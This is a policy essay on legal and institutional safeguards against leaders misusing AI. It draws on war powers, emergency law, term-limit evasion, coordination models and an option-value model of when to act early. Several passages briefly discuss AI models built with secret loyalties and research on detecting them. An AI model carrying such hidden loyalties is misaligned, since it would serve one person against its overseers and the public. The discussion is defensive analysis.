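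Whistleblowers have patchy protection. Federal employees have had some since 1978, and California protects a narrow group of AI company staff. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests a looser test for protecting staff on a government AI project. They would need only a reasonable belief that speaking up made a catastrophe less likely, rather than having to show a "substantial and specific danger". She would also let dissenting staff argue their case anonymously through a representative.

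A single national project would merge the leading AI developers under government control. Forethought recommends avoiding one unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If one is built, Forethought recommends keeping private partners, letting several companies sell access to the project's AI, and having both courts and legislative committees oversee it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create a board of technical experts whose approval the project would need before training a new model. Congress has adopted neither proposal. She notes that a president might be able to build much of the project without Congress by using the Defense Production Act to force companies to accept contracts, although lawyers dispute how far that power goes.

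A general federal AI law could fill some of these gaps, but *The Great American AI Act* (2026) was still a discussion draft in June. In September the Speaker of the House said his chamber's earlier ideas for AI legislation were obsolete.

### A deadline for wars

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto in November 1973, after years of war in Vietnam and secret bombing in Cambodia. A president who sends forces into hostilities must notify Congress within 48 hours. After 60 days he must withdraw them unless Congress has authorised the operation, though he can take another 30 days if the troops need the time to leave safely. Congress could also order an earlier withdrawal by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber but not the president's signature.

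Presidents usually send the notice but rarely accept the deadline. Presidents of both parties have largely regarded the law as unconstitutional, according to JURIST's *The 60-Day Clock Is Still Running* (2026), and they have used legal interpretation to avoid its limits. In 1999 President Clinton's lawyers argued that Congress had authorised the 78-day bombing of Yugoslavia by paying for it. In 2011 President Obama's administration argued that air strikes on Libya were not "hostilities", partly because American forces faced so little danger. Members of Congress sued both presidents, and the courts dismissed the cases without deciding whether either had broken the law.

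If little danger to American troops means no hostilities, a war fought by machines might never count as hostilities. The law's drafters could not have foreseen this, and it shows how automation can make an old limit meaningless without anyone repealing it.

The war with Iran has tested the whole War Powers Resolution. The war began on 28 February 2026, Trump notified Congress on 2 March, and the law's 60-day limit ran out on 1 May, according to CBS News. That day, Trump told Congress in a letter that hostilities had "terminated" with a ceasefire in April (Lawfare, 2026). Writers at Just Security replied that US military operations were continuing and that his definition of hostilities was deeply flawed.

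In June both chambers passed a concurrent resolution directing Trump to withdraw from the conflict with Iran, the first time this had happened in the years since 1973. CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* reports that it passed the Senate by 50 to 48, with four Republicans voting for it. By late July the conflict had escalated again, and the Senate rejected a further attempt to limit it. The war was still going on in late November.

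### The president's signature

The June resolution may have no legal force because of the Supreme Court's ruling in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An immigration judge had let Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born student who had overstayed his visa, remain in the United States. The law at the time let either chamber of Congress cancel such a decision, and the House did. The Court ruled seven to two that Congress can't make binding decisions this way. Anything with the force of law must pass both chambers and go to the president to sign or veto. A dissenting justice counted nearly 200 statutes with similar provisions.

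Prothom Alo's *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump* reports that legal experts consider it unsettled whether the 1983 ruling applies to war powers. If it does, a president can continue a war that majorities in both chambers have voted to end. Before the ruling, 51 senators and 218 representatives could end a war, but under it the president needs only 34 senators or 146 representatives to sustain a veto. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, but Anderson (2026), in *Congress’s Options for Ending the Iran War*, expects them to fall far short of the votes to override Trump. By contrast, South Korea's National Assembly could end martial law without the president's signature. It did so with 190 of 300 votes, which would not have met a two-thirds requirement.

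The *Chadha* ruling did more damage to the National Emergencies Act of 1976. A president who declares an emergency gains access to more than a hundred special powers in other laws. The act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution. After the ruling, Congress replaced this with a joint resolution, which a president can veto. In 2019 Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall after Congress had refused him most of the money. Both chambers voted to end it, the Senate by 59 to 41. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of overriding him.

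Emergencies also expire after a year unless the president renews them, which he can do alone, so the time limit hardly restrains him. The emergency that President Carter declared over the American hostages in Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

Under current law, a president with 45 loyal senators can keep an emergency going for as long as he is in office by vetoing any resolution to end it. A bill that Senator Mike Lee introduced in 2019 would end most emergencies after 30 days unless Congress voted to continue them. Those 45 senators would be too few to win that vote, and the president could not use his veto to keep his emergency powers, because they would lapse if Congress did nothing.

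Congress has had more success restraining presidents when it controlled the money. In 1973 it forbade spending on combat in Cambodia after 15 August. Nixon vetoed an earlier version but accepted the deadline because Congress had attached it to money the government needed, and the bombing stopped on schedule. Watergate had already weakened him, and a stronger president might have refused. Still, bombing requires money for fuel, and officials who spend money without authority commit an offence.

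### The dismissed inspectors

Inspectors general investigate fraud and abuse from inside federal departments. Since 2022 the law has required a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing one. On the night of 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email, without giving Congress either. Eight sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law. She declined to reinstate them, partly because he could send the notice, wait 30 days and dismiss them again.

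This was about as clear a breach as a court is likely to see, but the president still got what he wanted because the law itself only delayed a dismissal and didn't prevent one. Stronger protection might be unconstitutional. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Congress could not shield the sole director of a consumer finance agency from dismissal, and in 2025 it let Trump remove members of several independent agencies while their lawsuits continued.

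An auditor who works for the legislature is safer from dismissal by the leader. The US Comptroller General, who runs Congress's audit office, serves for 15 years and can't be dismissed by the president. But the office's powers are limited because it answers to Congress. In 1985 Congress required the president to carry out spending cuts that the Comptroller General had calculated. The Supreme Court struck the arrangement down a year later because an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws.

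An American law that froze purchases of armed robots whenever the audit office reported a certain number might fail on the same ground. A safer law would have the army's authority to buy them expire on a fixed date, and legislators would use the audit as evidence when deciding whether to renew it.

Courts restrain presidents best when someone with a direct stake can sue. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to avert a strike in wartime, and he returned them the same day. The mills' owners had an obvious right to sue. Members of Congress who object to a war usually lack that right, as would a legislator who suspected but couldn't prove that the president's AI was reading her email.

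### Evidence from other countries

Term limits are a good test because everyone knows the date on which a president must leave. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), the law professor Mila Versteeg and her colleagues studied 234 incumbents in 106 countries since 2000. About a third of those who reached their limit tried to stay, and about a third of those attempts failed, so roughly 22 of every 100 presidents who reached the limit succeeded in staying.

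Few presidents who tried to outstay their term limits simply ignored the constitution. Most sought to amend it, and others asked friendly judges to reinterpret it, postponed elections or installed a placeholder. A clear limit did some good even when a president got past it, because he needed other people's open agreement. Courts stopped few attempts, though Colombia's court stopped one in 2010. More often, attempts failed because of broad public resistance. In Burkina Faso in 2014, protesters set fire to parliament on the day it was due to vote on letting Blaise Compaoré run again, and he fled the country.

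These figures probably make term limits look a little more effective than they are. Some presidents leave because they are old, ill or sure to lose, and countries where rivals are already strong may be more likely to adopt a limit and keep it.

Emergency powers have a worse record. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If the normal risk were 4% a year, it would rise to 7%. Part of this increase must be because leaders who already want more power declare emergencies, and because the crises themselves do harm.

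In a 2018 paper on constitutional emergency powers, the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found that the easier it is to declare an emergency, the more human rights suffer. They also found that natural disasters of similar severity kill more people in countries whose constitutions give the executive more emergency power. They had not expected this, and they think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext. The higher death toll counts against the usual defence of broad emergency powers, that they save lives, though countries that write such constitutions may also be worse governed for other reasons.

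Adam Chilton and Versteeg compared six political rights and found that constitutional protection seemed to make a difference for the rights to form parties and trade unions, but mostly not for rights that people exercise individually, such as free speech. Their explanation is that a union has staff, money and a reason to defend its own right to exist. If they are right, a safeguard on AI would last longer if it were entrusted to an organised group that would lose something by its repeal.

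### Why limits hold when they do

James Madison, who helped draft the American constitution, doubted in 1788 that "parchment barriers" could hold back people who wanted power. He thought each branch needed both the means and a motive to resist the others. His plan assumes that legislators will defend the legislature, but many care more about their party. Cassidy and Swick (2026), in *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, write that Republican leaders have largely gone along with Trump because members fear losing their primaries, as many of them did in 2026 after he endorsed their opponents. They add that Congress has no legal way to force a disobedient president to follow a statute, so it has to rely on its control of spending, investigations and impeachment.

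The political scientist Barry Weingast offered a fuller explanation in 1997. In his model, two groups of citizens can stop a leader only if both resist. Suppose each group has 8, the leader wants to take 3 from group B, and a group loses 1 by resisting. If both groups resist, each ends with 7. But group A isn't the target, so it keeps all 8 if it stands aside. Group B can see this, and since resisting alone would leave it with 4 instead of 5, it gives in.

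Group A should help only if it might be the next target and expects B to help in return. With these invented numbers, giving up 1 now is worthwhile if the chance of losing 3 later is above one in three. The groups must also agree on what counts as an attack. Otherwise A may think the leader was within his rights when he attacked B, or B may think the same when he attacks A. Weingast argues that a constitution helps by settling in advance which acts both groups will resist. James II of England lost his throne in 1688 after he alienated the Tories, who had supported him, as well as the Whigs. The Declaration of Rights then listed acts that both parties would treat as breaches.

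This fits South Korea well, since there was little to dispute once soldiers were at the windows of parliament. It also fits the Iran war, where the dispute over the word "hostilities" gave Trump's party a reason to stand aside. Partisanship makes agreement even harder. In an experiment published in 2020, Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked Americans to choose between imaginary candidates who differed in party, policies and respect for democratic rules. Only a small fraction of voters abandoned a candidate they otherwise preferred because he had broken those rules.

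A legal limit can't last long once people are unable to enforce it, and AI could weaken both conditions for enforcement in Weingast's model. If a president's software quietly sends tax inspectors to opposition donors, people have no clear event to react to. If machines have replaced the soldiers and officials, the two groups may agree completely and still be unable to stop him.

### Scoring the AI proposals

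The limits that worked best had most of the following features. People of different parties could agree on whether the leader had breached the limit. The leader's power lapsed unless others renewed it. Somebody he couldn't dismiss could enforce the limit, and the limit didn't need his signature to work. The table applies these tests to the six proposals, assuming a legislature enacts each roughly as its supporters describe it, and to the 2026 accord as it stands.

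| Safeguard | Clear breach | Automatic expiry | Independent enforcer | Works without the leader's consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on partisan use | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Several suppliers | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Access for all parties | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Independent auditors | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
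| Limits on a national project | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| White House accord of 2026 | Partly | No | No | No |

The ratings are judgements, and the four tests come from a small number of cases. Access for all parties rates well because the people who would lose it are also the ones who would enforce it. An opposition senator whose login stops working will notice and can tell the press the same afternoon. But she depends on the executive to grant access first, and a president can refuse by citing secrecy.

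The ban on partisan use works badly because almost any government action helps some party. It would work better if legislators replaced the general principle with bans on a few specific acts, such as using government AI to search for compromising material on candidates or to write campaign messages. Officials could then recognise an illegal request without deciding whether a policy was partisan.

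The accord sets clear dates, but little else about it is clear. The companies choose their own auditors. Trump's AI task force oversees the accord. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), and both owe their posts to Trump. A good audit might still catch a company head who had built a secret loyalty into an AI model, but it would not constrain a president, because the accord doesn't limit how the government uses AI.

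Most of the proposals lack automatic expiry, which is probably the easiest feature to add. The American constitution already bars Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time. Congress could make all authority to use AI for domestic policing expire every two years unless both chambers renewed it. It could also refuse to fund the government's most capable models for the next year unless legislators of both parties had working access to them. A president who vetoed that funding bill would have no money for the models.

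A waiver can undo all of this if it lets a president suspend an AI safeguard by declaring that national security requires it. Cassidy and Swick give the example of sanctions on Russia, which Congress passed in September 2026 after a long debate and which Trump had waived by late October.

### When a safeguard becomes a weapon

A leader who captures a body strong enough to restrain him can use it against his rivals. Venezuela's comptroller general is supposed to fight corruption. In 2023 the comptroller banned María Corina Machado, then the leading opposition candidate for president, from holding office for 15 years. An AI auditor with the power to disqualify people or shut down companies could be used in the same way against a president's rivals, with evidence from their own computer systems.

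An early American case is the Sedition Act of 1798, which punished false and malicious writing against the government, Congress or the president. The Federalists who wrote it left out the vice-president, Thomas Jefferson, who led the other party, and prosecutors used it against his supporters. The Federalists also gave it a sunset clause, which would end the law on the last day of President Adams's term unless Congress renewed it. Jefferson therefore could not use it against them if he won the presidency.

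Trump's order on neutral AI carries a similar risk. It singles out diversity programmes, which his opponents tend to support, as a bias that models must avoid. A later president could as easily define neutrality to exclude models that conservatives like. The task force on AI could also favour friendly companies. One of its vice-chairs, Stan notes, is Emil Michael. He is the official who made the Pentagon's case for blacklisting Anthropic, which has agreed its audit deadlines with the task force.

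A politically captured auditor harms the people it targets and also weakens citizens' ability to resist a leader together. In Weingast's model, citizens resist together only if they trust the warning that prompts them to act. Once an auditor has made a few false accusations against the opposition, half the country will ignore a true accusation against the president.

The usual remedy is to require members of both parties to agree, but this can stop a safeguard from working. The US Federal Election Commission has six seats, no more than three of which may go to one party, and needs four votes to act. It often splits evenly and does nothing, which benefits anyone who has broken the rules. An AI oversight board with the same structure could avoid this by having its inspectors publish their findings after 30 days unless four of the six members voted to stop them. One party then couldn't block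 a report on its own president. To keep the board from being used to attack political opponents, it would have no power to punish anyone, and a prosecutor who wanted to use its findings would still have to prove them in court.

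## When does acting early beat waiting?

A board like that would be useless if Congress created it a year too late, but if it were created too early, its inspectors might look for the wrong things. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still steer it, but they know too little about the harm it will do to justify doing so. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

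Cars are an example. In 1910 a growing city could have planned its suburbs around trams fairly cheaply, but hardly anyone foresaw smog. By 1960 the smog was obvious, but millions of people lived where they needed a car to get to work.

The first half of the dilemma is weaker for leader misuse than it was for cars. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge thought people could avoid big mistakes by using what they know about similar decisions, even without detailed knowledge of the new technology. Historians and political scientists know a lot about how rulers escape control. Nobody knows which AI systems will matter most, but a legislature can forbid any one person to command all the armed force in the capital without knowing whether that force will consist of drones or walking robots.

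*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects usually become clear only after people have deployed it widely and built it into economic and social life, which also makes it hard to control. Control is even harder when the risk is misuse by leaders. Cars didn't give individual drivers power over the governments that regulated them, but a leader with AI becomes harder to restrain as the technology improves.

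Collingridge's remedies for this problem include keeping several options open and preventing any one technology from becoming too entrenched. Genus and Stirling add that many small units leave more choices than a few large, specialised ones. An army could follow this advice by keeping some human-crewed units near the capital, so it could switch off its machines and still defend the city.

### The evidence dilemma

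*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a similar problem for AI, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The report gives the example of a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model. Such a rule may already be growing outdated, because developers can now also improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers, which the threshold doesn't count.

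The report makes no policy recommendations. Its writing group included Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who want safeguards built now, as well as Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, who are wary of heavy early regulation. People on both sides can therefore accept that the dilemma exists and still disagree about which mistake is worse.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, partly resolves the choice between acting early and waiting. The researchers accept that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but they think it is too risky to wait for conclusive evidence of severe harm. They address some risks now and defer others until AI is closer to the relevant capability. They expect to see the deferred risks coming, as long as safety research speeds up alongside AI.

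Waiting for evidence is reasonable when researchers can test for a risk in a laboratory. It is less reasonable for misuse by leaders, because outsiders may not get to see the evidence. The plan may exist only in a leader's head, and the most important systems may be secret. Bengio and colleagues note that AI companies already have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use.

Competition between countries could also make waiting less informative. Shen argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* that governments learn less from each other's experience because they invoke national security broadly and treat AI rules largely as a contest. If so, a country that waits to see how another's limits on military AI work out may find that the results are classified.

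### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have a more exact way to think about waiting. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) begin by criticizing studies of pollution for treating uncertain damage as certain. They then ask how someone should decide whether to develop wild land when development is permanent and its costs will become clearer later.

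Suppose a dam would be worth 20, and the valley it would flood will turn out to be worth either 30 or nothing, with equal chances. Building now gives 20, which is more than the valley's expected value of 15. But if the government waits for a survey, it can keep the valley if the valley is worth 30 and build the dam if it isn't, which gives an average of 25. Even a government that doesn't mind taking risks should therefore wait, as long as the delay loses less than 5 in value. This gain from waiting is called quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information that comes from delaying an irreversible commitment.

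Critics of early AI laws use this reasoning to argue for delay, treating the law like the dam. But the OECD points out that a project's benefits and a policy's costs can both be irreversible, so the argument can favour either side, depending on which mistake is harder to undo. A legislature can repeal a bad statute, though this may take years and some damage may outlast the law, as it did with the encryption rules of the 1990s. Voters can't remove a ruler who no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Option value therefore supports early safeguards if legislators can correct them later, and counts against them otherwise.

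### A model with two periods

In a simple model with two periods, legislators first choose whether to build a safeguard or wait. In the second period, they learn whether a dangerous situation has arisen, such as a president gaining sole command of an automated force.

- *p* is the probability that the dangerous situation arises, and *H* is the harm it would cause.
- A safeguard built now costs *c* and prevents a share *e* of the harm.
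- A safeguard built later costs *c′* and prevents a larger share *e′*, because legislators know more by then.
- *q* is the probability that legislators can still adopt the later safeguard once the danger is real.

Building now gains *peH* − *c* on average. Waiting gains *pq*(*e′H* − *c′*), because legislators who wait pay for a safeguard only if the danger is real and they can still act. Building now is better when the first amount is larger than the second, which rearranges to:

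*c* < *pH*(*e* − *qe′*) + *pqc′*

Suppose the danger has a 5% chance of arising and would cause harm of 1,000. An early safeguard would prevent 30% of that harm and a later one 60%, and either would cost 5. These numbers are invented.

1. Building now prevents 0.05 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 15 of expected harm. After the cost of 5, the gain is 10.
2. Waiting gains 0.05 × *q* × (600 − 5) = 29.75*q*.
3. The two are equal when *q* = 10 ÷ 29.75, or about 0.34.

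Legislators should wait if they have more than about a one-in-three chance of still being able to act later. This is true even though the harm is so bad, because the later safeguard is twice as good and they rarely have to pay for it.

The result changes a lot if legislators can upgrade the early safeguard in the second period, also with probability *q* and at a cost of 5, so that it prevents 60% of the harm instead of 30%. Building now then gains 10 + 0.05 × *q* × (300 − 5), or 10 + 14.75*q*. This equals the gain from waiting, 29.75*q*, when *q* is about 0.67.

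| Chance of still being able to act later (*q*) | Wait | Build now, no upgrade | Build now, upgrade possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.4 | 10.0 | 13.7 |
| 50% | 14.9 | 10.0 | 17.4 |
| 80% | 23.8 | 10.0 | 21.8 |

When an upgrade costs the same as a new safeguard, the condition for building now simplifies to *c* < *peH*(1 − *q*). An early safeguard is worth building if it costs less than the harm it would prevent in cases where legislators would otherwise act too late. The quality of the later safeguard no longer matters, because legislators can get it for the same cost whether or not they build early.

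In the model, enormous stakes don't always favour building now, although people who want safeguards now often stress how terrible a permanent dictatorship would be. If *H* is enormous, the costs become negligible, and building now without an upgrade wins only if *q* is below *e*/*e′*, which is one half here. A poor safeguard that blocks a better one is therefore still a bad idea if legislators will probably get another chance. If the safeguard can be upgraded, enormous stakes favour building now at any *q* below 1.

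### What the model leaves out

The model's first version assumes that an early rule prevents any later improvement, and the second assumes that it doesn't obstruct one. The real effect is probably in between, since legislators who have just passed a law on military AI may not want to reopen it, and contractors who profit from it will defend it. If the early rule halved the chance of an upgrade, the break-even *q* would be about 0.45.

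An early rule can also help the later one. Inspectors who have counted an army's machines for three years will know which counting rules the army has learned to evade, and they'll have allies in the legislature. This would raise *q* for legislators who had acted early, but the model doesn't include this effect.

The early safeguard may affect the danger. If it keeps an opportunist from drifting into a position where he could seize power, *p* falls. But a leader might capture the safeguard and use it against his rivals. In the example, if that risk raised *p* from 5% to 6%, the gain from building now would fall from 10 to 3. A rise of about 1.5 percentage points would eliminate the gain, so it's worth putting a lot of effort into making a safeguard hard to abuse.

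In the model, *q* is the chance that a legislature will act against a leader who is already in a position to misuse AI and has a strong incentive to stop it. Legislatures often act after a scandal, but estimating *q* from laws passed against weak or cooperative presidents will make it look higher than it is.

### How long comparable safeguards have taken

Waiting succeeds only if a warning arrives before the capability does, legislators act on it in time, and the leader fails to stop them. If each step has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three is about 34%, almost exactly the first break-even point. Each step would need a chance of about 87% to reach the second break-even point.

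Some evidence on the second step comes from how long governments have taken to create comparable laws and bodies.

| Law or body | Start | In force or operating | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Patriot Act, expanding surveillance powers | Attacks of September 2001 | October 2001 | 6 weeks |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Government announces a taskforce, April 2023 | November 2023 | About 6 months |
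| USA Freedom Act, limiting bulk collection of phone records | Snowden leaks, June 2013 | June 2015 | 2 years |
| FISA, limiting intelligence surveillance | Press reports, December 1974 | October 1978 | Nearly 4 years |
| EU AI Act | Commission proposal, April 2021 | Enforcement powers over general-purpose AI, August 2026 | Over 5 years |

The last date comes from BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the report by Bengio and colleagues. The EU law is also an easier case than a limit on leaders, because it mainly restricts companies and exempts military and national security uses.

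Governments acted fastest when the executive wanted the new powers or body. The two American laws that restrained surveillance took two years and nearly four years, even though the presidents who signed them, Obama and Carter, supported them. A president who opposed such a law would presumably delay it further. The table also includes only successes, so it omits the Lieu and Markey bill on nuclear first use, which has been pending since 2016.

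A longer historical record also suggests that warnings alone aren't enough, and that better evidence can go unused for a long time. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published case studies of hazards such as asbestos, fisheries collapse and mad cow disease. In many of them, adequate information existed well before decisive regulation, but it didn't reach the right officials early enough or they discounted it. A British factory inspector warned about asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain completed its ban a century later. Since the agency chose hazards that had mostly turned out to be real, we can learn little from its cases about how often early warnings are wrong.

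Each year of delay in banning asbestos harmed more people, so even a late ban could protect everyone who came after. But a safeguard against a coup may prevent nothing if it arrives a month late.

### How fast AI is improving

A law that takes four years to pass would be quick enough if AI took twenty years to become dangerous in a leader's hands. The best recent evidence on the pace of AI progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

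METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup is rough. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Its main calculation, based on benchmark scores, gives 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration within the next year.

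If AI progress continues at double its old rate, a law that takes four years to pass, as FISA did, will arrive after eight years' worth of progress at the old rate. At 1.4 times the old rate, it will arrive after 5.6 years' worth. Suppose the dangerous capability is eight years away at the old rate. If progress stays at double that rate, legislators who start a four-year law today will finish just in time, but they will finish a year late if they first spend a year gathering evidence.

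But METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers, at one company, so its estimate is more relevant to hacking and AI research than to robots. So *q* should be lower for safeguards against secret loyalties inside an AI company than for limits on armed machines, which legislators can anticipate.

METR's work also provides a small test of how quickly people recognise a warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later. Anthropic studies its own models constantly and had invited outsiders to check, so a legislature watching a secretive army would probably take much longer to notice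 a warning.

Even then, the public couldn't see most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Someone who waits for clear evidence may find that the evidence is both secret and ambiguous.

### What the warnings of 2026 produced

Compared with most technologies, AI came with many warnings in 2026. The Pentagon punished a company for refusing to drop limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the American military used AI to produce about 1,000 targets in a day, and Anthropic announced it had reached its threshold for accelerated research.

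By early December these events had led to draft clauses in a defence bill, several court rulings and a voluntary accord with no announced way to enforce it, but apparently not to any new federal statute limiting how a president may use AI. Bengio and colleagues noted in February that a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn safety practices into legal requirements, but those requirements apply to AI developers.

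One year is a short time for Congress, and none of these events was an attempted coup. A coup attempt that used AI and narrowly failed might lead Congress to pass a law within weeks, though South Korea's slow work on a right to refuse unlawful orders is a reason to doubt this.

For statutes that bind a sitting president, *q* is therefore very probably below 0.67 and quite likely below 0.34. This is a judgement based on a handful of mostly American cases. For an AI company's internal rules, *q* may be higher as long as several people still share control, since Anthropic has revised its policy more than once in a year. It could fall very quickly if the chief executive no longer needed their agreement.

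### Which safeguards to start first

Under the model, the case for starting early is stronger for safeguards that are cheap, that legislators can correct and that take a long time to build. A long lead time lowers *q* for anyone who waits. The legislature should be able to amend a safeguard easily, but the leader should find it hard to remove, because a safeguard he can switch off himself isn't worth much.

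The table sorts the main proposals. Their drawbacks include expense, slower military action and the risk of abuse. The lead times are rough estimates of how long each proposal would take to become effective in a country like the United States.

| Safeguard | Cost | Can legislators undo it? | Lead time | What the model favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on detecting secret loyalties | Low | Yes | Several years | Start now |
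| Confidential register of AI that can use force or track citizens | Low | Yes | 1–2 years | Start now |
| Whistleblower protection for AI staff, in government and companies | Low | Yes | 1–2 years | Start now |
| Logs and separation of duties in AI training | Low to moderate | Yes | Months in a company, years by law | Start now |
| Second approval for armed machines used at home | Low while there are few machines | Yes | 2–4 years | Start now |
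| Narrow list of orders that government AI must refuse | Moderate | Yes | 2–4 years | Start now, and expand only after testing |
| Access to the government's best AI for all major parties | Moderate | Yes, through yearly funding | 1–2 years | Start now |
| Cap on the share of machines in the army | High once it applies | Yes | 2–4 years | Enact now, apply at a trigger |
| Second approval for fast-moving wars abroad | High | Yes, but perhaps not during a war | 2–4 years | Test now, decide later |
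| Screening candidates for malevolent traits | High | Hard if a leader captures it | 10 years or more | Research only |
| Government licensing of AI models | High | Hard | 3–5 years | Wait, unless other risks justify it |

Low cost strengthens the case for acting early more than any other factor. If a safeguard costs 1 on the model's scale instead of 5, and legislators can improve it later, building it now is better than waiting unless they are more than 93% sure of getting another chance. Research on secret loyalties is a good example of a low-cost safeguard. If the danger never appears, governments will have wasted some money, but the auditors they trained can find other work.

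Lead time matters most for research, because a legislature can't speed it up much in a crisis. Congress could pass a whistleblower law in six weeks if it had to, but it couldn't get a reliable test for hidden loyalties developed that quickly. Without such a test, auditors couldn't comply with a rule requiring them to run one.

Requiring a second approval to use armed machines inside the country is urgent because the army doesn't yet depend on them, so the rule would disrupt almost nothing today. If Congress waits until thousands are in service, engineers will have to change the software in all of them, and the president will have to give up a power he already has.

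At the bottom of the table, the safeguard's downsides come to 20 on the same scale and it prevents only 15 of expected harm, so adopting it early is worse than waiting, whatever *q* is. The cap on machines may be like this, since an army that stopped buying them while its rivals continued could lose a war. But legislators can avoid most of that risk by passing the cap now and making it apply only once a trigger is met.

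Suppose passing such a law causes a loss of 1, the cap causes a loss of 20 once it applies, and the trigger works with probability *t* when the danger is real. The expected gain is 0.05 × *t* × (300 − 20) − 1, or 14*t* − 1. A conditional cap would gain 6 even if its trigger worked only half the time, while an immediate cap would lose 5. This assumes false alarms are rare.

When a limit imposes little burden, adding a trigger is worthwhile only if the trigger is reliable. If the burden is only 5 when the limit applies, the conditional version gains 14.75*t* − 1, which exceeds the 10 from an immediate limit only when the trigger works more than about 75% of the time. A leader who can hide machines or replace the official who counts them may reduce the trigger's reliability below that level. Legislators should therefore reserve triggers for limits that would be very burdensome today and let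 the less burdensome ones take effect at once.

Licensing ranks last against leader misuse because it is expensive, hard to reverse and gives the executive power over the companies that might refuse its demands. Someone who worries more about terrorists using AI could reasonably rank it much higher. Winter and Bullock object that the precautionary principle gives little guidance on what to regulate. Licensing is an example, since the principle could justify adopting it to guard against criminals or rejecting it to guard against a government's own leader.
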